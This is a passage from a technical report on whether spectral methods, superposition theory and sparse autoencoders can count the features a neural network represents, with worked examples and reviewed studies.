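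These methods were designed to find a useful simplification rather than a complete count. An analyst who can model only five or six dimensions might examine just seven or eight eigenvalues. If there is no gap among them, the method doesn't suit the purpose, and the number of directions remains unknown. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) states that what counts as a large gap depends on the application.

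### Gradients of a learned predictor

A researcher can compute a trained network's gradients exactly, so the AGOP describes the directions the network uses. These may differ from the directions that matter in the task.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that a predictor's gradients can reveal the right directions before its predictions are accurate. They study kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. The inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial of r hidden directions. With d^(p+δ) samples, where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1, the predictor learns only the part of the target of degree p or less. Its AGOP approaches the AGOP of that part.

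One of their test functions depends on a single direction z in a space of 100 dimensions:

h(z) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

With d = 100, learning the fourth-degree part takes on the order of d⁴ samples, or 100 million. The linear part contains the direction, so on the order of d^1.5 samples, or 1,000, can be enough to find it. In the limit of many dimensions, the linear part alone gives an eigenvalue of 1 and the whole function gives 5. As the predictor learns more of the function, the eigenvalue grows but the count stays at one.

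Their experiments were consistent with the theory: for this function and another with two hidden directions, the estimated directions came close to the true ones while the prediction error was still large. Zhu and colleagues knew r and compared the first r eigenvectors with the true directions, so they did not test a rule for choosing r. Their theorem does imply a gap in large problems, because the first r eigenvalues stay above a fixed value while the rest shrink to zero. The theorem assumes that no single coordinate dominates the hidden directions, but the experiments suggest that recovery works more widely.

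The theorem also requires every direction to appear in the part of the task that the predictor has learned. Suppose the linear term used one direction and the fourth-degree term another. A predictor that had learned only the linear term would have one large eigenvalue because it used one direction, even though the task depended on two.

A recursive feature machine repeats this procedure: it fits a predictor, computes the AGOP, stretches the inputs along the leading directions and fits again. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the extra rounds substantially improved both the predictions and the directions. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, gave the first guarantees for the method, covering sparse linear regression and low-rank matrix recovery. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and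 Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, extended the theory to noisy data with several outputs. They bound the error in the learned feature matrix by a multiple of √(d/n), the square root of the aspect ratio, which also appears in the detection threshold for a spike.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports that a trained layer's WᵀW is nearly proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. Where this holds, matching gaps in the two spectra are nearly the same observation, so one does not independently confirm the other.

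### Gaps that open and close in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each stage the network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. If real images lie near an m-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional pixel space, moving off the surface changes the score sharply, while moving along it changes the score much less. The score's Jacobian then has d − m eigenvalues of large magnitude and m of small magnitude, so here the researcher counts the eigenvalues *below* the gap.

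Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024), in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, show that the position of the gap changes during generation. For a flat surface with Gaussian data, let t be the variance of the remaining noise and v the variance of the data along some direction. After multiplication by −t, the Jacobian's eigenvalue in that direction is

t / (t + v).

Suppose d is 100, and the data have variance 1 in 30 directions, 0.01 in ten and zero in the other 60.

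| Remaining noise, t | 30 directions, v = 1 | 10 directions, v = 0.01 | 60 directions, v = 0 | Dimension suggested by the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No visible gap |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 40 |

At first the noise hides the data's structure. Later, a gap separates the high-variance directions from everything else, and it is widest when t is the square root of the product of the two variances. Near the end that gap closes and another opens between directions along the surface and directions off it. Both 30 and 40 are correct counts, but at different noise levels, so a researcher has to say which noise level a count applies to.

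For a baseline, Ventura and colleagues place the data on a random flat surface, generated by a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The variances along the surface then follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. With 100 dimensions and 40 underlying variables of strength 1, they run from 0.34 to 6.66. A gap within the surface suggests groups of different strength only if it exceeds what this spread produces. The final gap has width v₋/(t + v₋), where v₋ is the smallest of the variances. (The printed formula uses the largest instead, which at t = 1 gives 0.87 rather than 0.25.)

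Ventura and colleagues tested the theory by training a network on data with 40 underlying variables in 100 dimensions, 30 with high variance and ten with low variance. The gaps appeared in the predicted order and gave the right dimensions. When they swapped the variances, so that ten variables had high variance and 30 had low, the high-variance group again separated first. The network had 100 outputs in both cases, so the gap depended on the data, not the number of outputs. Lin's toy model of superposition could not provide this kind of evidence. However, at one end of the spectrum, the trained network's singular values formed a separate group that the theory doesn't predict and that they don't explain.

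Spreading the variances evenly between 0.01 and 1 turned the intermediate gaps into a continuous slope. Natural images behaved similarly. A network trained on handwritten digits had a final gap that suggested about 100 dimensions, in line with an earlier estimate by the same kind of method. Intermediate gaps were scarce for CIFAR-10 and larger for a collection of celebrity faces. Nobody knows the true dimension of any of these datasets.

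Even a correct dimension would leave out some features. For example, the digit an image shows is a discrete property. If the images of each digit form a separate surface, a small step along the surface of 3s changes the slant or thickness of the 3 but never turns it into an 8, so digit identity does not add to the dimension.

### Combining variance with influence

*The Local Interaction Basis*, from the research organisation Apollo Research, combines activation variance with layer-to-layer Jacobians to find the directions that a network uses. It works backwards from the output:

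1. Compute the principal components of a layer's activations, discard those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to variance 1.
2. Compute the Jacobian to the next layer's features on every input, and stack all these matrices into one.
3. Find the right singular vectors of the stack and discard those with singular values near zero.

The first step removes directions that never vary in the data, such as the difference between two neurons whose activations are always equal. After rescaling, a singular value measures the effect of a typical change, so a direction with tiny variance can still rank highly if the next layer is sensitive to it. The third step removes directions that vary but have no effect.

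The Apollo team first tried the method on five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, they found about 14 irrelevant directions across the five models with PCA and only three with the new method. The new method's individual directions were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. Among the top ten directions in each of three layers of each model, 74 of 150 followed a single Fourier wave, compared with 68 for PCA. One model accounted for the whole advantage, and in the other four PCA was slightly ahead, 63 to 61.

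The results on small CIFAR-10 networks were better. The method found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. When the team replaced each activation along the direction with the average for the correct category, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports the interpretation, although the category explained only 54% of the variance along the direction.

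On language models, the method's basis was no more interpretable than PCA's. The first four directions in GPT-2 mainly tracked a token's position in the text, and one marked the first token. Most of the others had no clear meaning. Direction 105, for example, was most active on the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but it also responded to other text. The team could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between layers with a limited loss of accuracy, but this was also true for PCA. They suspect the method failed because it assumes there are no more features than dimensions.

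### The Jacobian of a random network

A gap or a wide spread in a Jacobian's spectrum can also come from depth. The Jacobian of a network with L layers is a product,

J = D_L W_L … D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where each W holds a layer's weights and each D holds the slopes of its activation functions. Because the layers multiply, modest differences in how much they stretch different directions can compound into very large ones.

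Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the spectrum for wide networks with random weights. In the simplest case, the L layers are linear, with Gaussian weights scaled so that the squared singular values average 1. The squared singular values then have variance L, and the largest is (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L, or roughly 2.7L. The table also gives the stable rank, a common measure of effective dimension, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

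| Layers | Variance of the squared singular values | Largest squared singular value | Stable rank at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 144 |
| 32 | 32 | 88 | 46 |
| 100 | 100 | 273 | 15 |

None of these networks has learned anything, yet the deeper ones appear to use far fewer dimensions.

The table describes networks that are much wider than they are deep, whose large singular values form a continuous tail. If the width stays fixed while the depth grows, actual gaps open. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) shows that each singular value grows or shrinks at its own exponential rate. For square Gaussian layers of width n, the rate of the ith singular value relative to the largest is

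½[ψ((n − i + 1)/2) − ψ(n/2)],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. *AC-PKAN* (2025), a paper on networks for physics problems, credits this formula to Newman's work in 1986. It implies that the ratio between the last two singular values roughly doubles with every layer, whatever the width. With ten neurons and 20 random layers, the tenth singular value is typically about a million times smaller than the ninth. A rule based on the largest ratio would therefore report nine features.

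The baseline also depends on the architecture. Pennington and colleagues prove that ReLU networks cannot avoid the growing spread, but networks with S-shaped activation functions can keep all their singular values near 1 if each weight matrix starts as a random rotation. According to *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018), networks whose layers add their output to their input can keep them near 1 with any activation function. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) notes that researchers have used such initialisations to train networks with up to 10,000 layers. In the experiments by Pennington and colleagues, a flat initial spectrum persisted for some time during training. As with activations, the natural comparison for a trained network is an untrained copy of it.

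### Jacobians of language models

Later studies computed Jacobians for much larger models than GPT-2. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) holds a model's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for a given text, which turns the model into a single matrix for that text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, the leading singular vectors translated into recognisable words, such as "bridge" and "highway". The stable rank of the matrix from the input to each layer fell steadily with depth.

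Stable rank also falls with depth in the random linear network, so its fall in these models doesn't by itself show that they concentrate on a few learned features. At the width (4,096) and depth (32 layers) of Llama 3.1 8B, the random network's stable rank drops from 1,024 to 46. A language model's layers add their output to their input, so its stable rank before training should fall more slowly, by an amount that depends on the initial weights.

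*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four language models, using texts that include poems and Wikipedia articles in six languages. It describes their singular values with power laws, which have no natural cut-off. To compare the Jacobians visually, the study keeps only the top 100 singular values of each, because the rest may be noisy. The number 100 was chosen for this comparison and does not estimate how many directions the models use.

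## Can eigenvalues count features that outnumber dimensions?

The Apollo team's method, like any count based on a layer's activation covariance, can find at most as many features as the layer has dimensions. Language models may store far more. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other, so if a layer with m dimensions stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and much of its theory comes from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

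### Five features in two neurons

The toy model, which Lin also used, compresses a list of feature values x into a few hidden neurons, h = Wx, and reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is one feature's direction. A feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and two hidden neurons, what the network learned to store depended on how often each feature was zero. When the features were never zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

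Storing an extra feature lowers the network's error, but overlapping directions cause interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of the others. In a linear network, this interference always adds at least as much error as storing the extra feature removes. A ReLU reduces the added error by setting negative interference to zero, and a negative bias can cancel small positive interference too.

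The pentagon works well if features take only the values 0 and 1. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. If each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and each output has a bias of −0.45, a single active feature reads as 1 and the other four read as 0. The scheme fails when two features are active together. Two neighbours each read as 1.45, while two non-neighbours both read as 0 and the inactive feature between them reads as 0.45. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active on only 2.3%, so the network rarely makes these errors.

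### Width limits the count

The covariance matrix of m neurons has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so no method that counts them can find more than m features, however much data the researcher collects.

The spectrum can also have a clear gap that gives the wrong number of features. Suppose a layer of ten neurons represents five independent features, each with variance 1, along unit-length directions that form a regular pentagon, with noise of variance 0.01. The first two eigenvalues are 2.51 and the other eight are 0.01. The eigenvalues fall by a factor of 251 after the second, a larger drop than in the three-feature example that opened this report. This gap correctly shows that the feature directions lie in a plane, but counting the eigenvalues above it gives two features instead of five.

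Adding up how much of the space each feature occupies gives the same total. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as the squared length of its direction, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between that direction, scaled to length one, and every stored direction, including its own. In the pentagon, each feature has a dimensionality of 2/5, so the five add up to 2. Shi and colleagues review a proof that the dimensionalities never add up to more than the rank of W, which is at most the number of neurons.

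### Many dictionaries, one covariance

A dictionary is a set of feature directions, written as the columns of a matrix W. Even below the limit set by the width, the covariance of the activations doesn't determine how many columns W has. Let the activations be h = Wf, where W has K columns and the K features in f are uncorrelated, each with variance σ².

1. The covariance of the activations is C = W Cov(f) Wᵀ = σ²WWᵀ. The dictionary enters only through WWᵀ.
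2. Take any matrix Q with K rows and L columns, where L is at least K, whose rows have length one and are at right angles. Then QQᵀ = I.
3. The matrix W′ = WQ is a dictionary of L directions, and W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.
4. A layer storing L uncorrelated features along the columns of W′ therefore has exactly the same covariance as the original layer.

L can be any whole number from K upwards. A suitable Q also gives all the new directions the same length, so the substitution doesn't require unusual-looking features. The dictionary can also shrink until it has one column per nonzero eigenvalue, and PCA gives this smallest version.

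Evenly spaced directions in a plane make the problem easy to see. A direction of length one at angle φ contributes

wwᵀ = ½I + ½ [cos 2φ, sin 2φ; sin 2φ, −cos 2φ],

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. For three or more evenly spaced directions, the second parts cancel, and the sum is K/2 times the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues are equal, so a layer of two neurons has no gap at all. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the standard name for directions that add up in this way, a tight frame.

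| Features | Eigenvalues if each feature has variance 1 | Feature variance that makes both eigenvalues 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, at right angles | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3, evenly spaced | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 5, evenly spaced | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 7, evenly spaced | 3.5, 3.5 | 0.29 |

With the variances in the last column, all four covariance matrices are identical. More data would only estimate this one matrix more precisely.

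The table also suggests a way around the limit, which is to add up the eigenvalues. If each feature has variance 1 and a direction of length 1, the sum equals the number of features (3, 5 or 7 in the table). Elhage and colleagues similarly count features in their toy model by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions. This total equals the sum of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) supports the method for models of this kind, where the lengths cluster near 0 or 1.

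For an unfamiliar network, however, the total variance gives only the product of three unknowns: the number of features, their average variance and their average squared length. Even in the toy model, the sum can give the wrong count. For the pentagon with squared lengths of 1.45, it would be 7.2 instead of 5.

### Correlated features

Correlation between features can produce one large eigenvalue that reflects many of them. For example, a layer might represent 100 legal terms that tend to appear in the same documents. If each term has variance 1 and a direction orthogonal to the others, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance has one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, even though the layer stores 100 features without superposition.

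Correlated features and overlapping directions can produce the same spectrum. For example, eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4 can come from two features at right angles with a correlation of 0.6, or from two uncorrelated features whose directions have a cosine of 0.6.

Sometimes the network does merge correlated features. Elhage and colleagues trained their model on three pairs of features. The two features in each pair were always active together but had unrelated values. With two hidden neurons and very sparse features, the six feature directions formed a hexagon. As the features were active more often, the pairs merged one at a time, and all three had merged once the features were active on about a quarter of inputs. The network stores only the sum of the two values for a merged pair, so counting one feature is correct for the layer, although the data contain two.

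Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied features with correlations from real text. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions, appeared in each passage. They then trained Elhage's type of network to compress and rebuild these lists, with each word serving as a known feature.

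They found that interference can help a network reconstruct its input. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network gives the two words similar directions, and the presence of one helps it reconstruct the other. The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81% of the passages that contained it. Months that are close in the calendar also appear together more often, and the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components. A reader of that plot could easily mistake the twelve features for two.

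Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition. In linear superposition, the directions overlap, but a linear decoder can still recover the feature. In non-linear superposition, only a non-linear decoder can. In a network with 800 hidden neurons and a recovery threshold of 0.5, they found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 words in non-linear superposition.

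Together the two groups contain 4,595 words, nearly six times the number of eigenvalues the layer's covariance can have. A stricter threshold would lower this total, but no cutoff on the spectrum could give a count close to 4,595.

Adding up squared lengths also fails under linear superposition. When correlations confine the data to no more dimensions than the layer has neurons, a linear network can reconstruct every word while the squared lengths add up only to the number of neurons, so the sum again measures the layer's width. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushes networks towards this solution, which needs smaller weights.

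### What could identify the features

A covariance matrix records only how pairs of neurons vary together on average. The full distribution of activations contains much more information, and under some conditions it determines every feature direction.

One such condition is independence. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, consider independent features mixed linearly into fewer observed variables. They cite an earlier theorem that the distribution determines all the directions, however many there are, if no feature is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel. The result fails with two Gaussian features, because suitable mixtures of them are also independent Gaussians and can't be distinguished from the original pair. Wang and Seigal show that with exactly one Gaussian feature and typical directions, m neurons are enough for up to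 m(m − 1)/2 features, which is 294,528 for the 768 neurons of the smallest GPT-2.

Gaussian noise in every neuron adds many Gaussian sources, but a classical theorem that Wang and Seigal use shows that the directions of the non-Gaussian features remain unique.

Finding the features from a finite sample can be very hard. The usual methods rely on fourth moments, which measure how often extreme values occur, and these can fail to tell the dictionaries in the plane apart. One such measure is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian variable. If the features are evenly spaced, have symmetric distributions and have variances that give an identity covariance matrix, then three features with an excess kurtosis of 3, five with 5, and seven with 7 all produce an excess kurtosis of 1.5 along every direction. The three dictionaries therefore have the same second and fourth moments. The feature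 directions can show up no earlier than the sixth moments for three features, the tenth for five and the fourteenth for seven.

Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, calculated how many samples it takes to find feature directions that the covariance doesn't reveal. They studied equally spaced directions in a plane, whose covariance is the identity at every rotation. They assumed that the researcher already knows the number of features, their distribution and their spacing, but not the rotation of the whole set. With ten features, finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees, with a success rate of at least 75%, requires at least 60 million samples, and they prove that about 15 billion are enough. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of features. They chose a deliberately difficult arrangement, and the features are not sparse.

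Sparsity makes the same problem much easier. If each of three evenly spaced features is active on 5% of inputs, about 95% of the nonzero activations come from a single active feature and lie on one of three rays. With seven features, the figure is about 85%. A scatter plot would show three rays in the first case and seven in the second, even where the covariance matrices are identical. The plot becomes less useful as more features are active at once. With 1,000 features, each still active on 5% of inputs, about 50 are active on a typical input and almost no activation comes from one feature alone.

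Sparsity is also necessary for recovering the features' values, even when their directions are known. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning red, green and blue to three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point. If at most two of the three values can be nonzero, each point corresponds to only one set of values.

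Eigenvalues become informative again if the researcher computes many covariance matrices. *Covariance-domain Dictionary Learning for Overcomplete EEG Source Identification* (2015) uses this idea to find more sources of brain activity than there are sensors on the scalp. It divides a recording into segments and computes a covariance matrix for each. If the sources are uncorrelated within a segment, its matrix is a weighted sum of the same matrices wwᵀ, and the weights change as different sources become active.

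For a network, the segments could be different kinds of text. A symmetric m × m matrix has m(m + 1)/2 separate entries, so a researcher can treat each covariance matrix as a point in a space of that many dimensions and count the dimensions the points span. Two neurons give three entries, so three features whose variances change independently from segment to segment would span all three dimensions and give the correct count. Five features would also give a count of three. For 768 neurons, the limit on the count rises from 768 to 295,296. Beyond that limit, the EEG method looks for sparse combinations of sources instead, which requires that only some sources are active in each segment.

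All these methods depend on assumptions that language violates to some degree. For example, "December" and "Christmas" are not independent, and their correlation may change from one kind of text to another. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a researcher searching for overlapping directions has to decide how many to look for, a problem that also applies to sparse autoencoders.

### Kernels between inputs

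A kernel matrix has a row for every input, so its size doesn't depend on the layer's width. A kernel of plain inner products still has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the layer has neurons, but other kernels can have more. In a version of the toy model with 50 features and ten hidden neurons, W and b contain 550 parameters, so the empirical neural tangent kernel can have up to 550 nonzero eigenvalues.

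A kernel that can have enough eigenvalues doesn't necessarily have one per feature. For example, squaring the inner product gives a kernel that depends on products of pairs of neurons. With two neurons there are three such products: h₁², h₁h₂ and h₂². On a dataset where one of K evenly spaced features is active at a time, this kernel has three nonzero eigenvalues whether K is 3, 5 or 7, so the count is right only when K is 3, by coincidence.

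A very narrow kernel has the opposite problem. Such a kernel scores 1 for two identical activations and almost 0 for any other pair. In the pentagon example, with 10,000 inputs and features that are independently 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise, each distinct activation contributes one eigenvalue, equal to the number of inputs that produce it.

| Active features | Number of eigenvalues | Expected size of each |
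|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5,905 |
| One | 5 | 656 |
| Two | 10 | 73 |
| Three | 10 | 8 |

The spectrum falls by a factor of nine after each of the 1st, 6th and 16th eigenvalues. The five eigenvalues from the 2nd to the 6th match the features, but nothing in the spectrum distinguishes them from the other groups. Most of the other eigenvalues correspond to combinations of features, so a researcher who counted the first 16 would be counting patterns of activity rather than features.

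The neural tangent kernel is more structured than this, but its gaps have other explanations too, as the drop at 50 in Lin's version of the toy model illustrates. To interpret a kernel's gap as a feature count, a researcher needs a kernel with at least as many eigenvalues as features and a reason to expect one large eigenvalue per feature.

### How many features a layer can store

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) examines how wide a layer must be to store K features when at most s are active at once. They assume that each feature adds its value times a fixed direction, and they compare two ways of reading the values back.

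Suppose a layer stores K features, of which at most s are active at once. Classical results show that a width proportional to s log(K/s) is enough with a non-linear decoder. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder can keep every error small on every allowed input with a width proportional to s² log K, and that it needs nearly that much. Doubling s roughly doubles the necessary width for a non-linear decoder and quadruples it for a linear one. With s fixed, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width for both decoders.

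The square comes from allowing for the worst case, in which interference from all s active features adds up in the same direction. Each feature's interference must then stay below about 1/s of the allowed error, so the cosines between directions can be at most about 1/s. Random directions have cosines that small only when the width is about s², ignoring the logarithmic factor.

On a typical input, much of the interference cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers random directions and a set of active features chosen independently of them. Without noise, all the errors stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

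(2s/ε²) ln(2K/δ).

For a million features with 20 active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this is about 3,060 neurons. Making all the cosines small enough to guarantee the result for every possible set of 20 takes about 88,000 by the same kind of estimate. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar difference when the task is only to tell which features are active. A layer of m neurons can then handle on the order of m/log K active features in typical cases, but only about √m in the worst case.

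These results are compatible with a bound that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts, because the two use different measures of success. For uncorrelated features, the bound implies that the shares of variance a linear decoder recovers add up to at most the width. Suppose a feature equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and a decoder is off by 0.1 every time. The mean squared error, 0.01, is about as large as the feature's variance, so the decoder explains almost none of the variance. But a cutoff at 0.5 identifies the feature correctly on every input.

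### How many features a layer does store

Capacity is only an upper limit on the number of features a layer stores. The number stored depends on the data and on training, so a layer with room for a million features might store three.

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied the number of hidden neurons. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more features, and sufficiently wide ones represented all of them. The number represented was always greater than the width.

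The width the network needs to represent every feature grows roughly in proportion to s log(K/s), where s is now the average number of active features. With 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, though the theory doesn't determine the constant factor. The expression has the same form as the classical limit for non-linear decoding. Below this width, leaving some features out adds less error than the interference from including them. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs a larger width to represent every feature.

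Training settings also affect how many features a layer stores. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that changing weight decay changes the fraction of features a toy model represents. Two layers of the same width, trained on the same data, can therefore store different numbers of features.

Guo and colleagues count the represented features by reading the lengths of their directions from W. The activation spectrum would probably not show the transition. Their approximation assumes that the represented directions overlap as little as possible on average. Such directions form a tight frame, so all the eigenvalues are equal both before and after the transition. In a layer of 200 neurons, going from 5,000 represented features to 10,000 would double every eigenvalue without opening a gap. Doubling the variance of the original 5,000 would have the same effect.

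## What would justify a claim to have found all of a model's features?

Guo and colleagues could count the features in their toy models because they had supplied the features themselves. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers estimate one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations. It converts an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

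z = ReLU(W₁h + b)  
ĥ = W₂z + c

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. The directions form a dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. A dictionary can be far wider than the layer, so it can hold more features than the layer's covariance matrix has eigenvalues.

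### Claims and disclaimers

Shi and colleagues report that a team at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 33.5 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The team found latents for code vulnerabilities, deception and many other topics, but expected to remain orders of magnitude short of a full list, and the dictionaries left up to 35% of the activation variance unexplained. OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, but Shi and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries do not yet give a reliable inventory of any trained model's features.

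Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes a more optimistic claim about neurons. It calls a neuron's positive and negative sides its poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that the network's own neurons are the right units to study. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize.

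We know how many neurons a network has, so we can check whether a list of them is complete. But a list of neurons with clear functions is a list of features only if the network represents nothing as a pattern across several neurons. Cammarata offers the 90% figure as part of a working hypothesis and notes that it depends on judgements about how to treat weak activations and what counts as a single function.

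Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

### Why a dictionary's width is not a count

The researcher chooses the dictionary's width before training. The width could still indicate the number of features if extra latents stopped reducing the error once the dictionary had learned them all. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that this would happen in the simple case where every feature is either on or off and has its own orthogonal direction. Each feature then needs exactly one latent, and a dictionary of width N learns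 the N most frequent features.

Real dictionaries have not reached such a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317).

By this formula, 31% is unexplained at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, so no width counts as complete. (The floor is an extrapolation, and a different method might get below it.)

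Extra latents can also reduce the training loss without finding anything new. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed this with data that had only two true features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Researchers call this feature splitting. Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they merge correlated features into one latent.

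Absorption is closely related to splitting. Suppose one latent stands for "begins with s" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the second latent's direction also includes the "begins with s" direction, it can reconstruct the activations equally well without the first. The penalty is then lower, so training favours a first latent that is inactive on "short". David Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the right first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. The label "begins with s" would therefore be wrong for some of the most obvious examples, including "short".

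Features with more than one dimension could inflate the dictionary's width the most. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that dozens of latents could share it, each covering a short arc, and that the loss kept falling as latents were added. They then simulated a dictionary in which the most frequent feature behaved this way and every other feature was either on or off. With 100 million latents, the dictionary learned only 3 million features, because the single continuous feature took up nearly all the rest.

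The outcome depends on two exponents, α and β. The frequency of the ith feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a continuous feature falls as n^(−β) when it receives n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as the total number of latents raised to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents find about 5.4 times as many features. Nobody knows these exponents for a real model. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early, so real dictionaries may avoid the problem.

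### Transplants, meta-dictionaries and repeated training

Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are basic units, so that a larger dictionary only adds more of them. Shi and colleagues review three of these experiments.

In the first, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. The added latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction. Together, they reduced the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed something.

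In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a meta-dictionary of 2,304 latents, to reconstruct the 49,152 latent directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance using about four meta-latents per direction. Many latents therefore look like combinations of simpler parts, which would make 49,152 too high as a count of basic units. The result doesn't establish that 2,304 is the right count, because the researchers chose that width too and 45% of the variance remained unexplained. They also analyzed only the directions and didn't check whether GPT-2 itself uses the simpler parts.

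Finally, they trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random seeds. For 94% of the latents in one, the other contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. An ecologist might use such an overlap to estimate a total, assuming that every species is equally easy to find. If two independent surveys each record 3,072 species and 94% of the first list is on the second, the estimated total is about 3,270. SAEs don't meet that assumption because they tend to find frequent features first, so two runs can find almost the same features and both miss the same rare ones.

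Agreement between runs also varies with the method. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output learned different features from different seeds, while others trained on the activations were stable. In work by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable latents were mostly rare and individually had little effect. Together they occupied subspaces that reappeared in every run, which suggests that the runs captured the same information but divided it into latents differently.

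### Evidence for a stable list

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a true list could exist despite this variation. It assumes that a model represents every text as an exact sum of fixed directions, with at most K active at once. It also assumes that the directions don't overlap too much and that the texts cover a rich range of combinations. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many directions at once on some texts. The number of features is then a property of the model, not of the method used to find them.

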